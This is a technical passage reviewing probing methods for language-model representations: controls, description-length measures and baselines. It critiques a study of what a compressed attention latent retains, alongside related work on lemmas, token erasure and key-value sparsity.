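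Shuffling the labels is still a useful check for leaks between training and test data and for layers chosen on the test set. It does not detect whether the probe has memorised the labels of individual words, because the shuffle also destroys the link between words and labels.

Shuffling labels tests different things depending on what the shuffle preserves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking nested brackets, where some labels are more common at certain positions. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, so every label keeps its position. On the bracket task, control probes scored between 24.15% and 24.32%, in line with the 24.23% obtainable from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

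Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, separate two ways of exploiting position. They let a model reason in writing and copy the vector of each reasoning token into a second run that must answer at once. The label is whether the second run then answers correctly. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. They trained probes on 25 tasks and two kinds of control:

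- The origin control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and a probe can learn it only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate and nothing else predicts the label.

| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
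| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control corresponds to Hewitt and Liang's random table, and the within-position control to the real table. A probe can use the position information in the vectors, but the true success rates vary too little between positions for this to help much. In Llama, position accounts for less than a sixth of the amount by which the real probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas found positive within-position selectivity for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on the task of judging causes.

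The second design also works for words. A researcher can shuffle the real labels among the occurrences of each word, so that "back" keeps its proportions of nouns, verbs and adverbs but context no longer predicts the label of each occurrence. A probe trained and tested on these shuffled labels can beat the word-level table only by chance. The gap between its accuracy and the accuracy of a probe trained on the real labels measures what the vector adds about the particular occurrence.

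### Untrained models

Another control keeps the architecture and the probe but replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the probe does as well on the random model, training has not made the property any easier to read.

The result of this control depends heavily on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, and their linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy. When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, theirs reached 38.8%. The two experiments also used different tag sets and trained their probes differently. A report of this control should say whether the word vectors were randomised too.

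Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, use reset models as the control when probing for named entities. They had built a control task for part of speech but saw no obvious way to extend it to names of several words, because a random label for each word ignores where a name begins and ends. Across seven models and six languages, probes on the trained models outperformed probes on their reset counterparts at every layer.

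That result rules out the architecture and the probe as the whole explanation. It does not show that the vectors mark names in context, because a model also learns during training which words are usually names, and a probe can use this to label a word without using its context.

### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy doesn't show how difficult it was for a probe to extract the labels. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, and that the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but the receiver also needs the probe, so a complicated probe adds to the total.

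One version, the online code, charges for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of $n_1$ labels at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid z_j)}.$$

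Here $B$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{b-1}$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks assigns to the label $y_j$ of a token with vector $z_j$. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the code long. Computing this code length requires only ordinary training runs on increasingly large portions of the data. The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the weights and requires a special kind of probe.

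Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with two hidden layers and about 950,000 training tokens:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kbit |

On layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than six points, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. On layer 0, selectivity is negative, but the code is still shorter for the real tags, so the vectors contain regularities that help predict grammatical tags. The variational code gives similar results, and code lengths changed little across ten probe designs.

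Description length is thus less sensitive than selectivity to the choice of probe, but it does not separate the contribution of the word from that of its context. Layer 0 vectors contain no context, yet they shorten the code for real tags to about a thirtieth of its uncompressed length. Measuring what context adds therefore requires comparing code lengths with those of a token-only classifier.

### Choosing a control for each property

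For token identity, most of these controls fail. If a control task gives each token its own random label, it only renames the classes, so accuracy stays the same and selectivity is zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for how many times a letter occurs in a word, also argues that control tasks do not apply when the word fixes the label. It instead trains and tests on different words, which is not an option for token identity. The remaining check is whether an untrained model, or a random projection to the same width, would preserve tokens equally well.

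For sentence boundaries, a control task depends too much on chance, because full stops mark most of the boundaries and a single random draw decides the label of every full stop. A better test uses only full stops, which holds the token fixed, and compares the probe with a classifier that uses the full stop and the token before it.

S and colleagues compare probe accuracy on the latent with accuracy on the residual stream but report no control task for either. The controls below would make such results easier to interpret.

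| Property | Most informative control | What a clear margin would show |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | The same probe on an untrained model of the same shape | Training helps the latent keep tokens apart |
| Syntactic role | The commonest label of each word, with labels shuffled among its occurrences as a check | The latent reflects the word's role in this sentence |
| Entity status | A token-only classifier, with both tested on names absent from training | Context helps to mark the token as a name |
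| Sentence boundary | A classifier given the stop and the previous token, tested on full stops only | The latent holds more than punctuation and a list of abbreviations |

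## What probes find in the compressed latent compared with the full vector

*Through the Bottleneck* (S and colleagues, July 2026) trains every probe twice, once on the latent and once on the residual stream. It judges what compression keeps by the retention ratio, which is the probe's accuracy on the latent divided by its accuracy on the residual stream. The two vectors are not independent, which limits what the comparison can show.

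### What the linear map guarantees

A probe on the full vector $h$ can copy any linear probe on the raw latent. The latent in the cache is also normalised:

$$c_{KV} = g \odot \frac{W_{DKV}\, h}{s(h)}.$$

Here $s(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates of $W_{DKV}\, h$, and $g$ holds one fixed weight per coordinate. A probe with weights $w$ on the latent therefore computes

$$w \cdot c_{KV} = \frac{1}{s(h)} \left(W_{DKV}^{\top}(g \odot w)\right) \cdot h,$$

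which is a linear score on $h$ divided by a positive number. The division changes neither the sign of a score nor which of several classes scores highest. A probe on $h$ can therefore copy every decision of a latent probe that has no offset, even though the normalisation is nonlinear.

An offset $b$ breaks the exact match. The latent probe then predicts the positive class when $u \cdot h + b\, s(h) > 0$, with $u = W_{DKV}^{\top}(g \odot w)$, and $s(h)$ is not a linear function of $h$. Standardising the coordinates has the same effect, because subtracting a mean adds an offset. The match also doesn't extend to AUROC, which compares scores between tokens, because each token has its own $s(h)$. Without the normalisation, these exceptions disappear. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trains probes on 64 principal components and maps them back to the full vector, offset included,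 with identical scores. The mapped-back probe has zero weight on every direction that the projection dropped.

Because the model computes the latent from $h$ alone, no classifier on the latent, linear or not, can beat the best possible classifier on $h$. If a trained probe scores higher on the latent than on $h$, the likely causes are overfitting on the longer vector, an offset, or chance.

A linear probe can score lower on the latent even if the down-projection kept the information, because the information may no longer be linearly decodable. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) gives a geometric example. A straight line separates two groups of points in a plane with room to spare, but after the points are projected onto a randomly chosen line, the chance that a single threshold can still separate them may be close to zero. The projected points usually remain distinct, so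 a nonlinear rule could still tell the groups apart.

### The model and the five probes

The 114-million-parameter model has 24 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a latent of 128. S and colleagues trained it for 16,500 steps on a mixture of 60% educational web text, 25% source code and 15% mathematical web text, then fine-tuned it for 7,200 steps on TinyStories. All the probe results come from the fine-tuned model, run on stories of the same kind.

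The probes use the 12,800 token positions, 2,560 of them for validation, at layers 0, 4, 8, 11, 12, 15, 20 and 23. The table gives the validation accuracy at layer 12, which the study singles out because it contains all five induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

| Property | Classes | Latent | Residual stream | Retention |
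|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a character's name | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Token identity | 32,768 | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| Position in the passage | 16 | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58.3% |
| Next token | 32,768 | 19.7% | 40.1% | 49.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that the latent is a "content-only representation" that keeps entities and discards position. They did not probe for sentence boundaries. The token-identity result can't replace that test, because an average over all tokens doesn't show how often the probe recognises a full stop.

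The low next-token score is unsurprising because the latent exists to let attention read the current token, while the residual stream carries the model's prediction of the next one. A fair baseline for this task would be a table listing the most common next token for each current token, but the study doesn't report one.

### Token identity across layers

Retention for token identity changes a great deal with depth:

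| Layer | Retention of token identity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% |
| 12 | 76.0% |
| 20 | 35.2% |
| 23 | 84.1% |

Rare tokens explain only part of the accuracy loss at layer 12. The residual-stream probe is right on 96.5% of validation positions, so at least that share must hold tokens that occur in training. If both probes used the same split, unseen tokens account for at most 3.5 percentage points of the latent probe's 26.6% error rate.

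At layer 0, however, the 6.5% shortfall cannot come from lost information, unless different tokens have identical latents. The latent there depends only on the token, and after division by the fixed weights $g$, all latents have the same length. The dot product of a latent with itself is therefore larger than its dot product with any other, so a linear probe that used each token's own latent as that token's weights would make no mistakes. Kvedaras and Rasymas relied on much the same fact when they recovered tokens by matching first-layer latents to the nearest vocabulary entry. The trained probe has to learn such weights from 10,240 examples, which is evidently harder in 128 dimensions than in 512. Part of the drop in deeper layers may have the same cause.

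S and colleagues suggest that retention recovers at layer 23 because the output must reconstruct token identity to predict the next token. This is not convincing, since the output needs the identity of the next token and the probe predicts the current one. The recovery could also come from a drop in the ratio's denominator, which is probe accuracy on the residual stream. If the last layers overwrite the current token there, that accuracy falls and the ratio rises, even if the latent is no easier to read than before. Li and Subramani found a similar decline for a word's dictionary form. S and colleagues do not report the separate accuracies for token identity at layers 20 and 23, which would show whether the denominator explains the recovery. They also caution that one dip and one recovery do not make a trend.

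### Is the entity result more than label frequency?

The entity result carries most of the weight in the study's conclusion. Accuracy at layer 12 is 95.5% on both vectors, and retention stays between 99.0% and 100.3% at all eight layers. (The abstract gives 98%, which doesn't match this range.)

A probe that never predicts "name" would produce the same pattern. Its accuracy equals the share of tokens outside names, which is the same for both vectors and at every layer, so its retention would always be 100%. Small differences in how closely each probe fits its training data would scatter the ratio slightly around that value. Retention would also be flat if information about names were equally readable from every layer, so a flat line is consistent with both explanations.

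Interpreting the probes' accuracy requires knowing the share of validation tokens that are not part of a character's name, which S and colleagues don't report. If the share is about 95.5%, as in the earlier example with 115 name tokens, accuracy provides no evidence that either vector holds entity information. If it is 80%, both probes remove more than three quarters of the baseline's errors, which is evidence that both vectors hold it. The *Pride and Prejudice* data suggested a baseline near 96%, though the figure for TinyStories could well be lower. If accuracy is at the baseline, AUROC for both vectors would be needed to determine whether they hold entity information.

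A lower baseline would still leave some doubt. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced the dataset, which language models wrote using only words that a typical three-year-old understands. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) counted recurring phrases in the stories and found "a little girl named" in 17% of them. A probe could find many names just from the preceding word "named".

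### Position: reduced, but not near chance

The probe assigns tokens to 16 position classes of eight tokens each, so uniform chance is 6.25%. Its 21.7% accuracy on the latent is about three and a half times chance, though S and colleagues describe it as barely above chance. The probe got roughly 556 of 2,560 answers right, compared with 160 expected from guessing. The standard error is 0.8 points if the tokens are independent, and the difference would be far too large to be luck even if clustering made that error several times larger. Accuracy ranges from 13% to 22% across the measured layers, so even the lowest value is about twice chance.

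To see what 21.7% could mean, imagine a probe that places the first $m$ classes perfectly and gives the same answer for all other tokens. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{m + 1}{16},$$

which equals 21.7% when $m$ is about 2.5. Perfect knowledge of the first 20 tokens and none of the rest would therefore be enough. On the residual stream, 37.2% corresponds to the first 40 tokens. The real probes probably spread their correct answers more widely, and accuracy for each of the 16 classes would show how.

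Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the stories. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of TinyStories. The longer opening "Once upon a time, there was a" is about eight tokens long, the length of one class. If the passages start where the stories start, a probe that detected this opening would gain about 3.7 points over a constant guess, about a quarter of the 15.5 points by which the latent exceeds chance. Later phrases such as "one day" also tend to appear at certain points in a story and could add more.

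The latent can also pick up position from sources other than the wording. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied three model families with rotary embeddings, none of which uses MLA. Rotary embeddings give attention only the distance between two tokens, but earlier tokens divide their attention among fewer predecessors, so attention still depends on absolute position. The first token is another source of position information because it can attend only to itself, which makes its vector a fixed signal that later tokens can read. After accounting for distance, Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position explained the largest share of the variation in attention for the first five tokens and only a small share after the first 25. In Llama, the effect was about as large for random tokens as for natural text, so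 wording cannot be the whole explanation.

Models that read text in both directions lack this source of positional information. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes for absolute position explained at most 32% of the variance in such a model with rotary embeddings, and up to 99% in a version with explicit position vectors.

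Cutting the passages at random points in the stories would separate the two explanations. A token's place in the passage would then have little to do with its place in the plot, so any accuracy above 6.25% would have to come mainly from the model's own traces of position. Passages of random tokens would be a stricter test, but they are very unlike what the model normally reads.

### Correcting the retention ratio

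The retention ratio is above zero even when the latent probe performs at chance. On the position task, a latent probe at chance would have a retention of 6.25/37.2 = 17%. If both probes ignore their input and always predict the majority class, retention is 100%. S and colleagues call the ratio misleading for position and recommend giving more weight to absolute accuracy whenever the residual-stream probe is weak. The problem is at least as serious when the residual-stream probe is accurate, because a high majority baseline pushes the ratio towards 100%.

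Subtracting the baseline $a_0$ from both accuracies fixes the zero:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{latent}} - a_0}{a_{\text{residual}} - a_0}.$$

This equals the ratio of the two skills over baseline, because the factor $1 - a_0$ cancels. For position, it is (21.7 − 6.25)/(37.2 − 6.25), or about 50%, whereas the ratio of the raw accuracies is 58%.

For entities the correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the residual-stream probe has an accuracy of 95.5% and the latent probe 94.5%, for a retention of 99.0%, the lowest value in the study. The corrected figure depends almost entirely on the missing baseline:

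| Majority baseline | Skill, residual stream | Skill, latent | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 94% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 95.5% | 0 | −0.22 | undefined |

A loss of one percentage point could thus be trivial, or it could be two thirds of everything the probe had learned.

The choice of baseline also affects corrected accuracy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) corrects accuracies against the best constant answer, which for a single label is the majority class. *Refit the Probe* uses uniform chance, which is one in eleven, or 9%, on its bracket task. A token's position alone gives 24% accuracy on that task, so the corrected scores overstate what the probe adds.

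The next table shows the correction applied to layer 12. The baselines for part of speech, token identity and next token are the rough estimates of 25% and 9% used earlier for such tasks. The last column is the latent probe's error rate divided by the residual-stream probe's error rate.

| Property | Retention | Corrected retention | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a character's name | 100.0% | 100%, or undefined | 1.0 |
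| Part of speech | 91.3% | 88% | 4.4 |
| Token identity | 76.0% | 74% | 7.6 |
| Position in the passage | 58.3% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Next token | 49.2% | 34% | 1.3 |

The two right-hand columns put the last four properties in nearly opposite orders. Compression hurts position much more than token identity when measured by corrected retention. The error counts show mistakes about the token multiplying by nearly eight, while the number of mistakes about position hardly changes. Both measures are valid, but they differ because a modest loss multiplies the few errors of an almost perfect residual-stream probe, whereas a probe that is already mostly wrong can't make many more errors. A claim that the latent keeps one property better than another should therefore include the probe's accuracy on both the residual stream and the latent.

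Even on the corrected scale, the compressed latent retains less next-token information than position information. Next-token information is about content, so the results do not divide neatly into content and position.

A stricter baseline, which ignores context, helps test how much contextual information remains in the latent. On newspaper English, a table that predicts part of speech from the word alone reaches 92% accuracy. The residual-stream probe exceeds that figure, but the latent probe reaches only 89.1%. The tag sets and texts differ, so the comparison is only a reason for caution. If such a table did equally well on these stories, however, the latent probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the latent holds anything about a word's role beyond the word itself.

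Dividing the passage into position classes discards information, because an answer that is one class off counts as a complete miss. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) instead uses probes that predict position as a number, and reports how much they reduce the average error relative to a constant guess, which was off by 2,016 tokens on average in texts of about 8,000. Applying this measure to both the latent and the full vector would show more fairly how much position information the latent has lost.

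### Projections to the same width

Corrected retention still combines the effect of having fewer dimensions with the effect of which directions the model learned to keep. Reducing 512 dimensions to 128 is likely to lower accuracy somewhat whichever directions are kept, but the study's conclusion is about the learned directions. Separating the two effects requires probes on other 128-dimensional projections of the same residual stream.

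The simplest comparison is a random projection. The researcher draws a 128 × 512 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, multiplies each residual vector by it, normalises the result in the same way as the latent, and trains the usual probe on the same tokens. For a rough estimate of the expected accuracy, suppose two equally common classes differ only in their average vector, and the vectors in each class scatter equally in all directions around that average. A random projection to a quarter of the dimensions keeps on average a quarter of the squared distance between the class averages, and so about half the distance. If the best linear probe on the full vector is 97.5% accurate, the best one on the projection is then about 84% accurate. Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

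One random projection is not enough, because the geometric example above shows that one projection can destroy a separation that another would preserve. Ten or twenty random projections would give a range of probe accuracies to compare with the learned latent's.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran a control of this type. They probed five models for properties of a story that bear on blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally, and repeated the probes on random projections of the vectors to 64 features. The probes on the full vectors generally did better. They stress that the projection keeps some of the original information, so its accuracy shows how much is lost through compression and is not a chance level.

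The second comparison uses the first 128 principal components, the directions in which the residual vectors of the training passages vary most. It is usually harder to beat, and very few components can be enough to predict a simple property. Kazei varied the number of components from 4 to 64 when predicting whether a model would answer correctly, refuse or confabulate, and the best accuracy for each target stayed within a five-point range. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, keeping only 64 components changed the AUROC of a simple probe for rhetorical questions by less than one point. So even if a 128-dimensional latent retains a yes/no property well, a standard compression method may retain it just as well.

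Properties with many classes probably depend more on width. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which predicts a speech model's vectors from known features rather than the reverse, found that word vectors kept about 57% of their contribution when reduced to 25 principal components and 29% when reduced to ten. Any narrow projection may lose information about token identity in a similar way.

Variance is an imperfect guide to importance. When *CARE* (2026), a method for converting trained models to MLA, removed groups of singular directions from the attention weights of Llama-3-8B, the damage did not consistently increase with the size of the singular values. A latent could therefore beat principal components by keeping directions that vary little but matter to attention.

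What would the outcomes mean?

- If the latent beats both projections on entities or parts of speech, training has favoured those properties.
- If it only matches the random projections, the retention reflects the width and says nothing specific about MLA.
- If it does worse than random projections on position, the model selectively removes position, as S and colleagues believe.
- If random projections also keep about half of the above-chance position accuracy, the fall from 37.2% to 21.7% is an ordinary cost of compression.

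Such baselines can clearly separate the effect of training from the effect of width. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026), a projection trained to keep certain misleading passages out of search results kept all of them out of the top ten, while random projections and principal components of the same width let them in for 53–97% of the test cases. A language model's latent is unlikely to show such a sharp contrast, because the projection was trained for the property being tested and the task was search rather than probing.

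### One model, one seed, simple stories

S and colleagues describe their study as an initial investigation meant to generate hypotheses. Every number comes from one training run of one model, and they suggest repeating the run with two or three more seeds. DeepSeek-V2 is about 2,000 times larger than this model. They warn about the simple stories and also note that they did not repeat the probes on the web text, code or mathematics from the first stage of training.

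They also did not train a matching model with ordinary attention. They raise this as a limitation of their claim about induction heads, but it affects the claim about position too. Without probes on the keys and values of such a model, we can't tell whether the separate rotary key is what keeps position out of the latent.

Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models*, trained matched models on 100,000 synthetic children's stories. With rotary embeddings, a latent that cut the cache by 72% raised the loss on new text by 4.4% compared with ordinary attention, and one that cut the cache by 86% raised the loss by 10.3%. S and colleagues' model cut the cache by 81%, which falls between the two. Unlike that model, Mehta and colleagues' models compress keys and values separately, but their results make it likely that this much compression removes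 something useful.

This fits poorly with another conclusion of *Through the Bottleneck*, that the latent is wider than necessary. The paper bases that conclusion on the singular values of the down-projection, where on average 59 of the 128 directions account for 99% of the sum of squares. The directions with small singular values may still separate tokens, and a probe can use them by giving them large weights. Training probes on only the 59 strongest directions would test whether the others matter.

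Most of the missing checks would be easy to run, because S and colleagues did all their analyses on a single T4, a modest graphics card, and published their code and data. Only the additional seeds and the matched model with ordinary attention would require new training.

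## The same properties in larger models and in sparse codes of keys and values

In the small model of S and colleagues, probes recovered parts of speech and token identity less well from the latent than from the residual stream. Studies of larger models provide much better evidence about the residual stream, but they cover only some of the four properties. Most of the evidence about keys and values comes from compression experiments, which provide little information about any particular property.

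### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters in six languages. Their English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from a Universal Dependencies treebank. Each probe reads the residual stream at a word's last token and predicts either the word's lemma (one of 7,848) or its inflection (one of eight labels, such as "plural" or "past"). The table shows the accuracy of linear probes in four of the models.

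| Model | Label | Start | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Lemma | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| | Inflection | 93.9% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lemma | 84.5% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 65.4% | 59.9% |
| | Inflection | 91.3% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Lemma | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| | Inflection | 94.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
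| Llama-3.1-8B | Lemma | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| | Inflection | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |

Always predicting "singular" would be right for about 36% of the words. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the inflection probe makes 96% fewer errors than that baseline. Each of the eight labels belongs to only one part of speech, with two for nouns ("singular" and "plural") and three each for verbs and adjectives. A probe that gets 97% of inflections right therefore distinguishes nouns, verbs and adjectives at least as accurately. Li and Subramani did not test dependency relations, so this result doesn't extend to them.

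Much of the inflection accuracy is already there at the start, so the form of the word accounts for most of it. In the control task, which assigns each word form a random inflection label, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B is right 87% of the time at the start but only 46–50% of the time at the four later depths, while accuracy on the real labels rises. The probe therefore relies less on memorised words in the deeper layers, where inflection is still easy to read.

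Lemma selectivity in English never exceeds 0.18. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. But the control is a weak test for lemmas, as it is for token identity, because when every lemma has a single form, random labels only rename the classes. Chinese is close to this case, with 11,237 forms for 11,184 lemmas, and its selectivity is practically zero. In Russian, which has almost three forms per lemma, selectivity reaches 0.22. Turkish has slightly more forms per lemma than Russian, yet its selectivity is near zero in most models, so the number of forms per lemma can't be the only factor.

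Lemma accuracy is lower at the end than at the start in every model tested on English, but the decline is not always steady. For some other languages, accuracy peaks later. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on Russian lemmas starts at 31.5%, reaches 96.0% a quarter of the way through the model and ends at 69.6%. The tokeniser probably splits many Russian words, so the last piece doesn't identify the word until attention has added information from the earlier pieces. In a small model trained only on Russian, accuracy starts at 89.6% and declines from there.

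Part of the gap between the two labels may arise because lemmas are harder to predict than inflections, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. There are thousands of lemmas, many of them rare, and only eight inflections. That difference can't explain why lemma accuracy also fell during the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, since the task stayed the same. Training seems to make word identity harder to decode with a linear probe.

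In nearly all these models, lemma accuracy on the residual stream also drops over the last quarter of the layers. This makes it more plausible that the small MLA model's retention of token identity rose in the last layer because accuracy on its residual stream dropped similarly, rather than because its latent became more readable.

### Token identity inside split words and names

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to the tokens of a word that is split into several. They trained separate linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the next one, using 428,000 tokens of mixed text.

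At most token positions, the current and previous tokens become gradually harder to decode in deeper layers. At the last token of a word split into several tokens, or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both drops sharply within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

If the probes failed because they saw too few names in training, they should also fail on the first and middle tokens of names, but Feucht and colleagues found no comparable drop there. However, the probes learned from all kinds of tokens, so they may miss information that the model stores in other directions at the end of a word, which makes "erasure" a strong term for a drop in linear accuracy.

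Later work treats a word's last token as the place where the model assembles the word. Li and Subramani read every word at that position, citing two studies from 2025. Their results are compatible with erasure, because a model can make the piece "astern" hard to decode while keeping "northeastern" readable.

Erasure is a poor indicator of which tokens belong to names, because it also affects ordinary words. Feucht and colleagues computed a score from the drop in the probes' confidence between layers 1 and 9, and used it to divide Wikipedia articles into units. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the recurring multi-token units found with Llama-2-7B, but only 5% of those found with Llama-3-8B. Recall was below 2% for both models, so the score cannot replace an entity probe.

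Token-identity accuracy for a probe on compressed latents should be reported separately for the last tokens of split words and for single-token words. Errors on the last tokens of split words may come from how the model processes words, which is harder to argue for errors on single-token words. Comparing the accuracy on each group with that of a probe on the residual stream at the same layer would show whether compression adds to the loss.

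### Eight active features for a key

The studies above probe full-width vectors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Address Book*, instead examined keys and values, using sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder takes a vector of 128 numbers from one attention head and rewrites it with a dictionary of 4,096 features. For a key $k$, the code and the reconstruction are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(k - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{k} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

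ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest entries. The researchers trained the autoencoders with 32 active features at layers 2, 16 and 30 of models such as Yi-6B and Mistral-7B. They then varied the number of features kept and measured the cosine similarity between the original vector and its reconstruction. The last column of the table is the squared cosine, which is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the reconstruction's direction.

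| Vector in Yi-6B | Features kept | Cosine similarity | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, layer 16 | 8 | 0.81 | 66% |
| Key, layer 30 | 8 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Value, layer 2 | 8 | 0.86 | 74% |
| Value, layer 30 | 8 | 0.66 | 43% |
| Value, layer 30 | 16 | 0.77 | 59% |

Ma and colleagues describe a cosine of 0.81 as recovering over 80% of the key's directional information. That is generous, because the two vectors are still 36 degrees apart and a third of the squared length is missing. The paper is also inconsistent about the cosine, which one caption gives as above 0.86.

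A baseline is missing here too, since Ma and colleagues vary the number of features from 1 to 128 but don't include zero. The decoder adds the fixed vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to every reconstruction, so if all keys in a head point in roughly similar directions, even a code with no active features would score well. The zero-feature result would serve the same purpose as the majority-class baseline for a probe.

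Their conclusion that keys are sparser than values holds in the deep layers, but at layer 2, eight features reconstruct the values about as well as eight features reconstruct the keys in later layers.

Ma and colleagues also claim that the features change with depth, from word patterns at layer 2 to grammar at layer 16 and meaning at layer 30. The evidence is a set of ten short inputs, for which they inspected the most active features. Some of the examples fit the descriptions badly:

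- At layer 2, one feature responds to both "of" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. They take this as a trace of short word sequences, but a single sentence can't rule out other explanations.
- At layer 16, two features supposedly track function words. One of them responds most strongly to "wrote" in a sentence about *Romeo and Juliet*.
- At layer 30, separate features supposedly distinguish a river bank from a bank that holds money. The clearest responses are to the words "water" and "money", so these features may simply detect those words.

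Another problem with the "bank" example is that the words that settle the meaning in "He went to the bank to deposit some money" come after "bank", so the key for "bank" cannot reflect them. A better pair would put those words before "bank".

With 4,096 features and ten inputs, it's easy to find some feature that matches almost any description. The claims are useful as hypotheses for probes, but testing one would require many labelled tokens, held-out texts and a baseline that uses only the token. Ma and colleagues provide none of these for their feature descriptions, though they put reconstructed keys back into the models, which tests whether the models can use them.

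### Why keys and values need separate probes

Other measurements also find more redundancy in keys. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KV-CoRE*, collected the keys and values of all heads in a layer and computed the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrices. A singular value measures how strongly the vectors extend in one direction. The effective rank summarises how many directions matter:

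$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is $r$ if all $r$ singular values are equal, and it is close to 1 if one dominates. Dividing it by $r$ gives a score between 0 and 1, where lower means more compressible. The table shows averages over layers on Alpaca, a dataset of general English instructions.

| Model | Keys | Values |
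|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Qwen3-8B has 1,024 key coordinates per layer, so its keys effectively use about 460 directions and its values about 770, assuming full rank. The gap between keys and values is much smaller in Gemma-7B. Chen and colleagues do not subtract the average vector before computing the singular values. A large component common to all keys would therefore lower the keys' effective rank, but it would not affect a linear probe with an offset.

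*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map from the keys of five other heads explains on average 76% of the variance in a head's keys. As OLMo-2-7B trained, the key matrices of heads in the same layer shared more and more directions, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. When the researchers stored only some heads and rebuilt the rest, rebuilding keys did much less damage than rebuilding values.

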